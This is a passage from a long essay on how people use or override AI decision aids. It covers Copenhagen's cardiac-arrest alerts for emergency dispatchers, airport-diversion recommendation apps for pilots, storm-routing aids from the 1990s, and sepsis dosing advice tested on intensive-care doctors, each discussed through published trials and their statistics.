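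The connection to the autopilot doesn't give TCAS any of the information it lacks, but a second Airbus function partly compensates for the gap. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent of an aircraft nearing the altitude its crew has selected. In most level-off encounters, the information TCAS lacks is that selected altitude, which the autopilot already has. According to Airbus, the function reduces resolution advisories in congested airspace. Pilots should then receive fewer commands that they have good reason to think unnecessary, and so be less likely to form a habit of ignoring them.

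## Emergency call handlers and cardiac arrest alerts

In Copenhagen, a computer system transcribes calls to the emergency number, 112, and shows an alert on the dispatcher's screen when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest. Unlike pilots, who must obey a collision warning, dispatchers are allowed to ignore the alert.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness, so the caller is always somebody else. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance comes. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, but they have missed about a quarter of arrests. They also get little practice, because arrests make up less than 1% of calls and each dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year.

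### Who knows what during a call

In the system described in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), speech recognition software turns the call into text, and a second model estimates from the text how likely a cardiac arrest is, updating the estimate every second. If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the estimate rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again and may cross the threshold for an alert.

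The dispatcher hears the same words as the system, but also hears sounds that it ignores, such as the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest. The developers made the system disregard background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs had set off false alarms. The system also works only in Danish, while many dispatchers can follow a call in English or German.

The biggest difference is that the dispatcher can ask questions. The decisive fact is often whether the patient is breathing normally, and at first neither she nor the system has this information. The caller can usually find out within seconds if asked. The system doesn't suggest questions, so it depends on hers. Her questions can also trigger an alert, because if she suspects an arrest she starts asking about one, which makes the call resemble the arrest calls in the training data. An alert may therefore partly repeat her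 own suspicion, much as the radiologists' AI repeated what they had already seen in the X-ray.

When an alert appears, the dispatcher is supposed to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that she may then disregard the alert. The screen shows neither the words that triggered it nor the system's confidence.

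### Recorded calls from 2014

The system first did well on old recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, ran it on 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which involved cardiac arrests that nobody had recognised before the call.

| | System | Dispatchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% |
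| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |

The drawback was more false alarms, roughly 2,900 compared with 1,300 for the dispatchers. The system also used the complete recording, whereas a live alert is useful only while the caller is still on the line.

The dispatchers recognised only 10 arrests that the system missed, while the system recognised 117 that they missed. In those 117 calls, the dispatcher was less likely to have asked about consciousness, and the caller was more often unable to reach the patient. These counts understate the dispatchers' contribution, because the system was analysing conversations they had conducted, so its 84% recognition rate partly reflects their questions.

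Dispatchers compared more favourably with a similar model in Sweden. Byrsell (2024), in *Race against time*, reports that the model recognised 86% of 851 arrests and dispatchers 84%, although the model was faster. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table*, an evidence review by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), adds that the model recognised 52 of these arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers recognised 38 that the model missed. Acting whenever either the model or the dispatcher suspected an arrest would have raised recognition from 86% to 90% in Sweden, but only from 84% to 85% in Copenhagen.

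### A trial with the alert shown or hidden

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 to test whether the alerts helped in live calls (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The system flagged a suspected arrest in 5,242 calls, and the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw each alert. After they excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those where resuscitation had already begun, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

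| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time of the alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The data are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points fewer arrests recognised with the alerts to 7 points more. Dispatchers who saw the alerts missed 22 of 318 arrests. They would have missed about 30 at the rate of the group whose alerts were hidden. The alerts may have prevented about eight misses, or the difference may be chance.

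### Why the alerts changed so little

The best-supported explanation is that dispatchers had little room to improve. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of about 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Across all the calls that the system processed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests. They did better in the trial because it included only arrests that the system had flagged, and when a conversation contains enough signs of an arrest for the system to flag it, a dispatcher usually recognises the arrest too.

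Late alerts are a weaker explanation here than they were for the trauma doctors, many of whom had answered before the recommendation appeared. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after it appeared, on average, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared, so the alert saved almost no time. It could easily take a dispatcher 20 seconds to repeat two questions and wait for a frightened caller to answer. The averages don't show how many dispatchers had already made up their minds when the alert came, and the trial doesn't report that number.

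In the group that saw the alerts, 82% of them were false alarms. Zicari and colleagues suggest that this may have caused alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. But the alerts were too rare to be a constant interruption. About 65 dispatchers shared 2,581 of them over 16 months, or two to three each per month. Each dispatcher would have received a correct alert only about every ten weeks, which gave them little chance to learn when to trust the system.

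The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. The lead researcher introduced the system at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and dispatchers then had a month to try it. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have provided more training. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers distrusted the alerts, partly because they couldn't tell what had triggered them. Both explanations are plausible, but every dispatcher in the trial had the same training and the same unexplained alert, and the trial didn't measure trust.

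Explanations might not have fixed the problem, since they made medical students more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Showing a dispatcher the words that triggered an alert would have the narrower use of letting her see whether the system had picked up something she had missed or was only reacting to the answer she had just heard.

Dispatchers who saw a correct alert recognised the cardiac arrest 93% of the time. The trial shows that most of them would have done so without the alert, but it does not show that they refused to follow it. Amann and colleagues' statement that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts therefore risks exaggerating how much they ignored the system.

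### When the dispatcher is not convinced

An alert is strong evidence of cardiac arrest, because in the trial period the system flagged 85% of arrests and 2.6% of other calls, a ratio of about 33 to 1. But arrests are rare, with about 1 for every 151 other calls, so the chance that a flagged patient was in cardiac arrest was still only about 18%.

Even 18% overstates how often the alert is right when the dispatcher has doubts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert, including the hidden ones, would have led dispatchers to recognize 54 more arrests. It would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response, an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor, to 1,519 calls that weren't arrests and had received a lesser response. These figures suggest that the alert is right only about once in 29 times when the dispatcher is unconvinced, though this is a rough estimate because the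 54 arrests come from a more restricted set of calls than the false alarms.

The dispatchers' judgment therefore helps little in finding arrests but a lot in ruling them out. More than half of the arrests they suspected were real, compared with 18% of those the system flagged. Unlike the forecaster with the umbrella, a dispatcher who discounts an alert usually knows no decisive fact that the system lacks. She has drawn a different conclusion from much the same words. Grove and Meehl distrusted this kind of override, but here it is correct 28 times out of 29.

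Sending the full response is still worthwhile if failing to recognise an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary dispatch. This threshold is harder to meet than it may seem, because most patients die even if the dispatcher recognises the arrest. If recognition raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, recognising the 54 extra arrests would mean two or three more survivors, with more than 500 unnecessary dispatches for each. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would rise by 2.7%. A well-staffed service might accept that, but in a service short of ambulances, somebody else could wait longer for one.

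The trial also randomized which false alarms dispatchers saw, so it could have shown how false alarms affect dispatch in practice. But the researchers excluded these calls from the main comparison, which left open whether visible alerts led to more unnecessary dispatches. Nearly two thirds of all false alarms got the full response, perhaps because many of the patients were seriously ill in other ways, but the published figures don't separate calls with visible alerts from those without.

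### Asking again, or asking something else

Repeating a question takes far fewer resources than sending a doctor, so even an alert with a one in 29 chance of being right can justify asking again. The trial doesn't report how often dispatchers repeated questions in response to alerts.

The check can fail because the caller may give the same wrong answer twice. Gasping occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests, according to ILCOR, and callers often mistake it for normal breathing. Researchers report gasping more often than any other obstacle to recognition. It can also cause the system to miss arrests. In one study of arrests that the Copenhagen model missed, the caller had said the patient was breathing normally in 28% of cases.

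Asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly and feel for breaths, as some services do, may work better, although recognition rates in studies of this method range from 61% to 93%. Dispatchers could also treat every unconscious patient as a cardiac arrest without asking about breathing. One study estimated that this would raise recognition from 90% to 100% but triple the number of unconscious patients whom dispatchers wrongly treat as arrests.

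Sweden changed the questions its dispatchers ask and retrained them, without adding an AI alert. Byrsell found that dispatchers then recognised 92% of the arrests that were recognisable from the call, up from 85%, and that the median time to recognition fell from 113 to 94 seconds. However, ambulances left later, after 110 seconds instead of 88. The study compared the two systems without randomisation, so other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that dispatchers can get better at recognising arrests without an AI alert.

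### Trials since Copenhagen

When ILCOR reviewed the evidence in 2024, the Copenhagen trial was the only randomised test of such alerts. A second was under way in the Australian state of Victoria, where call-takers have historically missed more than 20% of arrests. The Heart Foundation, an Australian charity, said in 2022 that this trial was testing whether an AI tool improves recognition of cardiac arrest during emergency calls.

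*Saving CARDIAC ARREST patient lives with artificial intelligence* (2020), from Victoria's healthcare safety agency, Safer Care Victoria, describes a tool that would show call-takers the likelihood of an arrest and record whether they accept or reject its advice. Researchers could then see which alerts call-takers reject and how often they are right to do so, a question left open in Copenhagen.

The project's web page, Safer Care Victoria's *artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*, reported encouraging early results from the model in August 2021 and said final outcomes were due by March 2022. The page now lists the project as completed but gives no outcomes. As of late 2026, the team does not appear to have published the trial's results.

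Other researchers have worked on the step after recognition, which is giving the caller resuscitation instructions. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised more than 90% of the arrests but began instructions in fewer than two thirds. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, an account by one of the developers, describes an AI agent that coaches the caller through chest compressions. In blind comparisons based on real emergency calls, the agent's instructions scored higher than the dispatchers'. The callers had received their instructions from a person, so the comparison couldn't show whether a panicking bystander would follow the AI's.

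## Pilots choosing where to divert

Airline pilots who have to choose a new airport in mid-flight can radio air traffic control or their company for information, much as a Copenhagen dispatcher who doubts an alert can ask the caller another question. How much they can ask depends on the reason for the *diversion* (landing somewhere other than the planned destination). A passenger's heart attack leaves minutes to decide, while a closed destination may leave an hour. Pilots are free to reject a computer's choice of airport, although they must obey a TCAS command.

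Much of the work in a diversion is gathering facts about runways, weather and fuel from separate tools. Many airlines teach pilots to decide in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: collect the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, pause, decide, execute and check. Pilots at some airlines fill in a table by hand as they go.

For *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a tablet app that fills in such a table automatically. They tested four versions with two captains and 30 first officers from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot worked alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator and used one version in three emergencies, so eight pilots tried each version.

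### Four versions of one table

Every version listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | No table | Plain table, nearest airport first |
| Recommendations | No table | Up to three recommended airports at the top, with possible problems in yellow or red |
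| Hints | Table with possible problems in yellow or red | The same table with colours adjusted to the emergency, nearest airport first |
| Both | As for hints | As for recommendations |

The hints, which Zhang and colleagues call *continuous support*, changed with the situation. For example, the app marked a 16-knot crosswind after an engine failure but not in normal flight. The recommendations came from a formula that gave each airport points on every criterion and added them up, with heavy penalties for failing one. The formula used no machine learning, but it had so many criteria that a pilot would still struggle to tell why one airport scored highest.

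The researchers told pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, which is a form of feature transparency. They also encouraged pilots to consider anything they would on a real flight.

### Hamburg closes and Hanover fills up

In the third scenario, a flight from Sharm El Sheikh was about an hour from landing in Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The app recommended Hanover first, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was running out of room. The app had no data on this traffic. The scenario came from a pilot who had experienced a similar situation.

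The pilots didn't know how full Hanover was, but they had good reason to suspect a problem, and the four pilots who helped to design the scenario brought it up without prompting. Air traffic control knew, and with an hour available, the participants could easily have asked. When a participant proposed to ask, or guessed that Hanover would still have space, the researchers answered that it was already running out of capacity. The experiment therefore measured whether the pilots thought of the traffic at all.

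| | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose Hanover | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover only for other reasons | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots without AI, but the 95% interval runs from 0.92, a slight reduction, to 39.18. Zhang and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.02. A two-sided test would give about 0.04, which is borderline evidence because they also compared the other two versions with the one without AI.

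The reasons pilots gave weaken it further. Two of the pilots without AI never mentioned traffic and avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. Their table listed the nearest airports first, whereas the recommendations put Hanover at the top, so the order of the list may explain part of the gap. If we count only the pilots who thought of the traffic, the comparison is five against two. A gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in six if recommendations had no effect.

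The experiment also doesn't establish that hints are safer than recommendations, because a difference of six against four, or six against three, could easily arise by chance in groups of eight. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, later summarised the result as less overreliance with hints. The difference is in that direction, but the numbers are too small to support the claim on their own.

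Two features of the design may have made Hanover more attractive than it would be on a real flight. The Hamburg scenario always came last, after two scenarios in which nearly every pilot ended up agreeing with the app. The researchers had meant the first of these to build trust. Pilots who asked what their company wanted also learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

Feature transparency didn't prevent the error. Participants in the demand experiments had the private fact on the screen, but the pilots had to think of the traffic themselves. People can use a list of a system's inputs to check whether it considers a fact, but only once they have thought of that fact. The statement of what the system used may still have helped some pilots, but the experiment couldn't detect this because every group received it.

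### Red marks on a wet runway

Half of the pilots with hints chose Hanover although the app never recommended it to them. The app's colours may have influenced their choice. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, with braking described as "medium to good", and the app marked this in red.

Pilots without AI saw the same words in plain text and either briefly dismissed them or said nothing about them. Many pilots who saw the red marks also considered the runway safe, but they found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," and considered Hanover for that reason. Three of the eight pilots with hints looked specifically for airports without marks.

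Colouring a fact implies a judgment about how much it matters, so a red mark on a harmless runway works like weak advice to land elsewhere. As with the trauma display, highlighting can also draw attention away from something the screen omits, in this case the traffic.

### Starting from the situation or from the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which pilots reasoned. In *forward reasoning*, a pilot works from the situation to a decision, while in *backward reasoning*, the pilot starts from a recommendation and checks it.

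The contrast was clearest in the second scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with hints had been looking at the table before anything went wrong, and five of the eight had a plan ready for an urgent landing. Six of the eight pilots with both hints and recommendations treated the app's recommendation, Casablanca, as confirmation of a choice they already had in mind. Pilots with recommendations alone more often considered Casablanca first, then looked for reasons against it or checked that no other airport was much closer.

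Both routes led to Casablanca, which 31 of the 32 pilots chose. The researchers had expected resistance because the pilots who advised them preferred to stay in Europe. Fourteen participants said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The app had no information about this preference, and these participants correctly gave it little weight in an emergency. People in the demand experiments failed to make this kind of adjustment.

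In the Hamburg scenario, only three of the pilots who had recommendations alone set them aside and worked out their own options. The only two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic were among these three. This fits the idea that people stay close to the first answer they see, though the pattern comes from eight people.

Preparation helped less when the emergency differed from the one pilots had prepared for. In the first scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva, and pilots spent several minutes dealing with it before choosing an airport. By then the aircraft had moved and their earlier assessment of the situation was out of date. Even so, six of the eight pilots with hints generated options of their own, whereas all eight with recommendations alone began from the app's list. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing, and those plans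 did little to help them find a convenient airport near their destination.

Confirmation can speed up a decision, but it should add only a little confidence. A pilot who used the app's table to plan for Casablanca is, like the radiologists, getting a second opinion based largely on the same data.

### Changing the criteria until the app agrees

Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria behind them, for instance by relaxing a limit they thought unimportant. Zhang and colleagues call this negotiating with the system. Pilots did it in five of the 48 decisions made with recommendations, either because they disagreed with a criterion or because the app had left out the airport they favoured.

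Editing the criteria can show a pilot which one is causing a disagreement with the app. One participant tried to make the app recommend his preferred airport, failed, and reconsidered. Others succeeded and took the result as confirmation, which is harder to justify. A pilot who is willing to keep relaxing limits until the app recommends Berlin will get that recommendation whether or not Berlin is a good choice, so it is no evidence for Berlin.

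The app had no criterion for traffic, so no edit could have made it account for the traffic at Hanover. One pilot suggested a blank column that crews could fill in. A pilot who thought of the traffic could then have entered it there, and the blank column might also have reminded crews that the table was incomplete.

### Decision times

| Scenario | Urgency | What the app lacked | Differences in average decision time |
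| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine failure | Medium | Nothing that changed the choice | Compared with no AI, recommendations were 85 seconds faster, hints 99 and both 119 |
| Heart attack | Extreme | The preference for landing in Europe | Both were 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone |
| Hamburg closure | Low | Traffic at Hanover | No clear differences |

After the engine failure, the gains over the version without AI were statistically clear for hints and for the combination, and borderline for recommendations alone. The 82-second gain in the medical emergency is less certain (p = 0.073), and the data are compatible with anything from a 6-second delay to a 170-second gain.

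Pilots decided no faster with recommendations alone than with hints in any scenario. Zhang and colleagues think pilots spent the time a recommendation saved on checking it. In the medical emergency, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with either recommendations or hints, because most pilots just checked whether the nearest airport was suitable.

Timing started when pilots opened the app or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded any earlier preparation. That is reasonable if pilots have little else to do while cruising, but part of the time saved comes from doing the work earlier.

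The main limitation is that the scenario with the important missing fact was also the least urgent, so the study doesn't test how pilots handle time pressure and missing information together. During the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots in each group with hints considered only the first airport in the list, as did four of those with recommendations alone. Pilots who search that narrowly might overlook a missing fact even more often than they did over Hamburg. But pilots who had prepared a plan during a quiet hour might have asked about the airport in advance.

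Each pilot also worked alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots. A second pilot might have asked about the traffic or accepted Hanover as readily as the first.

### What the pilots asked for

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the app's greatest value was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the version without AI provided. The German Aerospace Center's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) similarly reports that pilots want a system that prepares and displays everything they need for a diversion.

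Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or saw no use for them. According to Zhang and Reicherts, pilots in earlier interviews had said both that they would not trust an AI system blindly and that they didn't want to review each of its recommendations. Both preferences are hard to satisfy with a system that gives only an answer, but easier with one that helps with the steps before the answer, because pilots then check the facts as part of making the decision.

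The most common question, raised by 17 pilots, was what the app took into account. They wanted to know whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the runway margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the app had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. These pilots mainly wanted to compare the app's figures with what they already knew.

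The pilots also wanted room for their own considerations. One argued that the app should stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and let the crew consider which airports they knew well and where the company wanted the aircraft. Another, by contrast, wanted a system that could judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit.

A captain suggested that the app hold back its recommendation until the pilot had chosen, and compared this to working with a first officer. If a captain names a favourite airport first, the first officer tends to agree, so the captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. Other pilots wanted to set their own criteria before seeing any recommendation, and then have the app suggest criteria they had forgotten.

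### Flying around storms in the 1990s

Three decades earlier, researchers had seen a computer's suggestion narrow pilots' thinking. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The computer proposed a route to the last ten without being asked.

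One flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and automatically proposed a route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. The pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong and that summer storms in Texas are volatile, so they had reason to reject the route. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose it, compared with three who could ask the computer for a route and four who received one automatically.

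A NASA report on the experiment, *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route change. The counts were four pilots and one, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the pilots' comments as they worked are more informative.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic proposals examined more than one direction in detail, so most were not following the computer blindly. Several considered a route to the west, saw moderate turbulence forecast near its end, and ruled it out for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the storms moved. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route, although he had just chosen the computer's. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label. The pilots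 looked for alternatives but judged the western route more strictly than the computer's.

On another flight, drawing a route may have helped because pilots had to zoom in on the map to choose the next leg, which showed them how close the storm was. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes steered further away from it. Eighteen of the other 20 took the computer's route, which passed closer, mostly after viewing it on a national map. Both routes were acceptable, but the pilots who drew their own had thought more about errors in the forecast.

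Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of them had not looked at the winds. Only one of the other 20 pilots went south. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route, and another drew the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion from the computer.

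Withholding recommendations is therefore not a complete solution. Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them, but warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one. They also wanted pilots to keep the tools for planning their own routes, because people with the same facts can reasonably disagree. On the fourth flight, 17 pilots went north of a storm to save a little time and fuel, ten went south to stay clear of its likely path, and three kept to the original route.

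*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) concluded from both groups that an early suggestion changes how people assess the situation as well as which option they prefer.

### Tests since the Hamburg experiment

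Nobody appears to have repeated the Hamburg experiment. Lead researcher Tony Zhang's staff page at LMU Munich lists no such study as of November 2026. Zhang and Reicherts describe a test of the same idea with language models, in which people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One tool recommended funds, while the other asked people to write out their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had missed.

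People who wrote a plan first diversified their investments slightly better and made fewer trades. But they found the direct recommendations a better source of new ideas, and they were evenly split on which approach they preferred. Writing a plan also takes effort, so the method suits an investor better than a pilot who has to divert because a passenger is dying.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested diversion aids under more realistic conditions. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator with flaps that had jammed after take-off. Their app ranked airports by distance, remaining fuel, spare runway length and crosswind. It weighted these equally unless the pilots changed the weights. This was a simpler form of the editing in the earlier app. The crews liked the ranking and reported a low workload.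 But the failure wasn't urgent and no crew flew without the app, so the study can't show whether the app improved their decisions.

In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed 14 pilots a related design by video call, again using malfunctions that left plenty of time. The pilots rated the design favourably overall, but they could not operate it themselves.

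Another DLR system monitors the route during normal flight, much like the hints. Ternus (2024) argues in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* that routine use would give pilots the experience they need to judge its advice in an emergency. This is an advantage over TCAS commands, which a pilot may receive only once in several years. In a test with 18 pilots, more detailed explanations did not raise trust overall, but by the second session pilots who had them felt better informed about how far to trust the system. Ternus (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*. However, pilots who feel well informed may still not think of the traffic at Hanover.

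*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (2026) used a survey of professional pilots to train systems that predict which airport pilots would choose in an emergency. Such a model could learn that many pilots would rather land in Faro than in Casablanca, but it could not learn from a survey what an airline wants on a particular afternoon or how many aircraft are already heading to Hanover.

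DLR's pilot advisory system was still a demonstrator as of June 2026, according to *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (DLR, 2026). For a newer project, Hawkeye, which updates its ranking of airports throughout the flight, DLR plans to have pilots fly the same simulated scenarios with and without the system. This would provide the comparison missing from DLR's earlier tests. It would also fill the gap left by the Hamburg experiment if one of the scenarios were both urgent and affected by something the system didn't know.

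## Intensive-care doctors and unsafe treatment advice

An intensive-care doctor can follow half of a recommendation and change the treatment an hour later, whereas a pilot can land at only one airport. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid, a *vasopressor* (a drug that raises blood pressure, such as noradrenaline), or both. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, but too little of either can also be fatal. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient over the next hour.

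### How past patients become a dose

The best-known system for this decision, the AI Clinician, learned from hospital records. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it with the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, the system uses vital signs, blood tests and other measurements to place the patient in one of 750 groups. It can recommend 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. For each group, it uses data from past patients to estimate which treatment gives the best chance of survival, allowing for later treatments.

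The records don't fully capture why doctors chose a treatment, which can distort the advice. Suppose that, among patients with similar measurements, a vasopressor lowers the death rate from 10% to 8% for those who look well and from 40% to 30% for those who look ill. Doctors treat patients who look ill more often, so 90% of untreated patients look well, compared with 20% of treated patients. In the records, 13% of untreated patients and about 26% of treated patients die. A system without information on who looked ill would recommend withholding a drug that helps both groups.

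Doctors can often get some of the missing information within minutes. Eleven of the 24 clinicians who tried the rebuilt system said they would want to check the patient themselves. They could raise the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked. Their plans also included conditional steps that a single dose leaves out, such as giving fluid now and adding a vasopressor in two hours if the patient's blood pressure hasn't risen.

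### Six patients in a simulation suite

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice from being followed. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care doctors each visited six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Doctors chose doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and chose again. They also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, and whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

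The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
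| Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share of unsafe recommendations that were stopped, but that figure includes cases in which doctors let the advice through and asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have stopped it. The percentages imply that doctors let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven of those. They asked for help at about the same rate across all the unsafe cases, so there is no sign that doctors who missed the danger were especially likely to ask.

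A doctor who refuses to let a dose run automatically can still be influenced by it. Vasopressor doses changed eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which analysed half of the same doctors, reports that the average change, 0.08, was twice the typical distance between one doctor's first choice and the group's average. Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight on advice, the measure used in the demand experiments, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. This looks like constant weighting, in which a doctor always moves the same fraction of the way towards the advice and so moves furthest when the advice is most extreme.

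### What colleagues contributed

Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked for one more often than senior doctors, 70% of the time compared with 28%. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of the worst doses.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it, and none switched the other way. Two switches are too few to estimate how often such pressure works.

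The script also left out most of what a nurse contributes on a real ward. Doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. A nurse who has done this all night knows how the patient responded to the last increase, information that the system and a newly arrived doctor may lack. The simulated nurse could give only standard answers, so the experiment measured her influence when she had no private information to share.

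### Whether explanations expose unsafe advice

The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation: how the dose compared with the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past patients had most influenced the recommendation. In theory, a doctor puzzled by a dose can use them to find the mistake.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. When the advice was unsafe, these doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen 37% more often, but mostly on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose from an average of 75 to 94, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often. How useful they said an explanation was had no relation to how much they had looked at it.

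Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice. However, they showed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so the explanations were of little use for finding what was wrong with an unsafe dose. The study therefore can't show whether a genuine explanation would have helped.

Other experiments give more reason to doubt that explanations help people reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice about antidepressants. In another, advice influenced participants who weren't clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality. Explanations had the same effect on the medical students.

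The clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* found advice more useful when they could see which measurements had influenced it. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time when they hadn't seen the advice. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, then noticed that the explanation didn't include it. The explanation listed only the five most influential measurements, and a doctor can't tell from such a list whether the system lacked a measurement or had it and gave it little weight. A complete list of inputs would show whether the system had the measurement.

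### Accepting part of a recommendation

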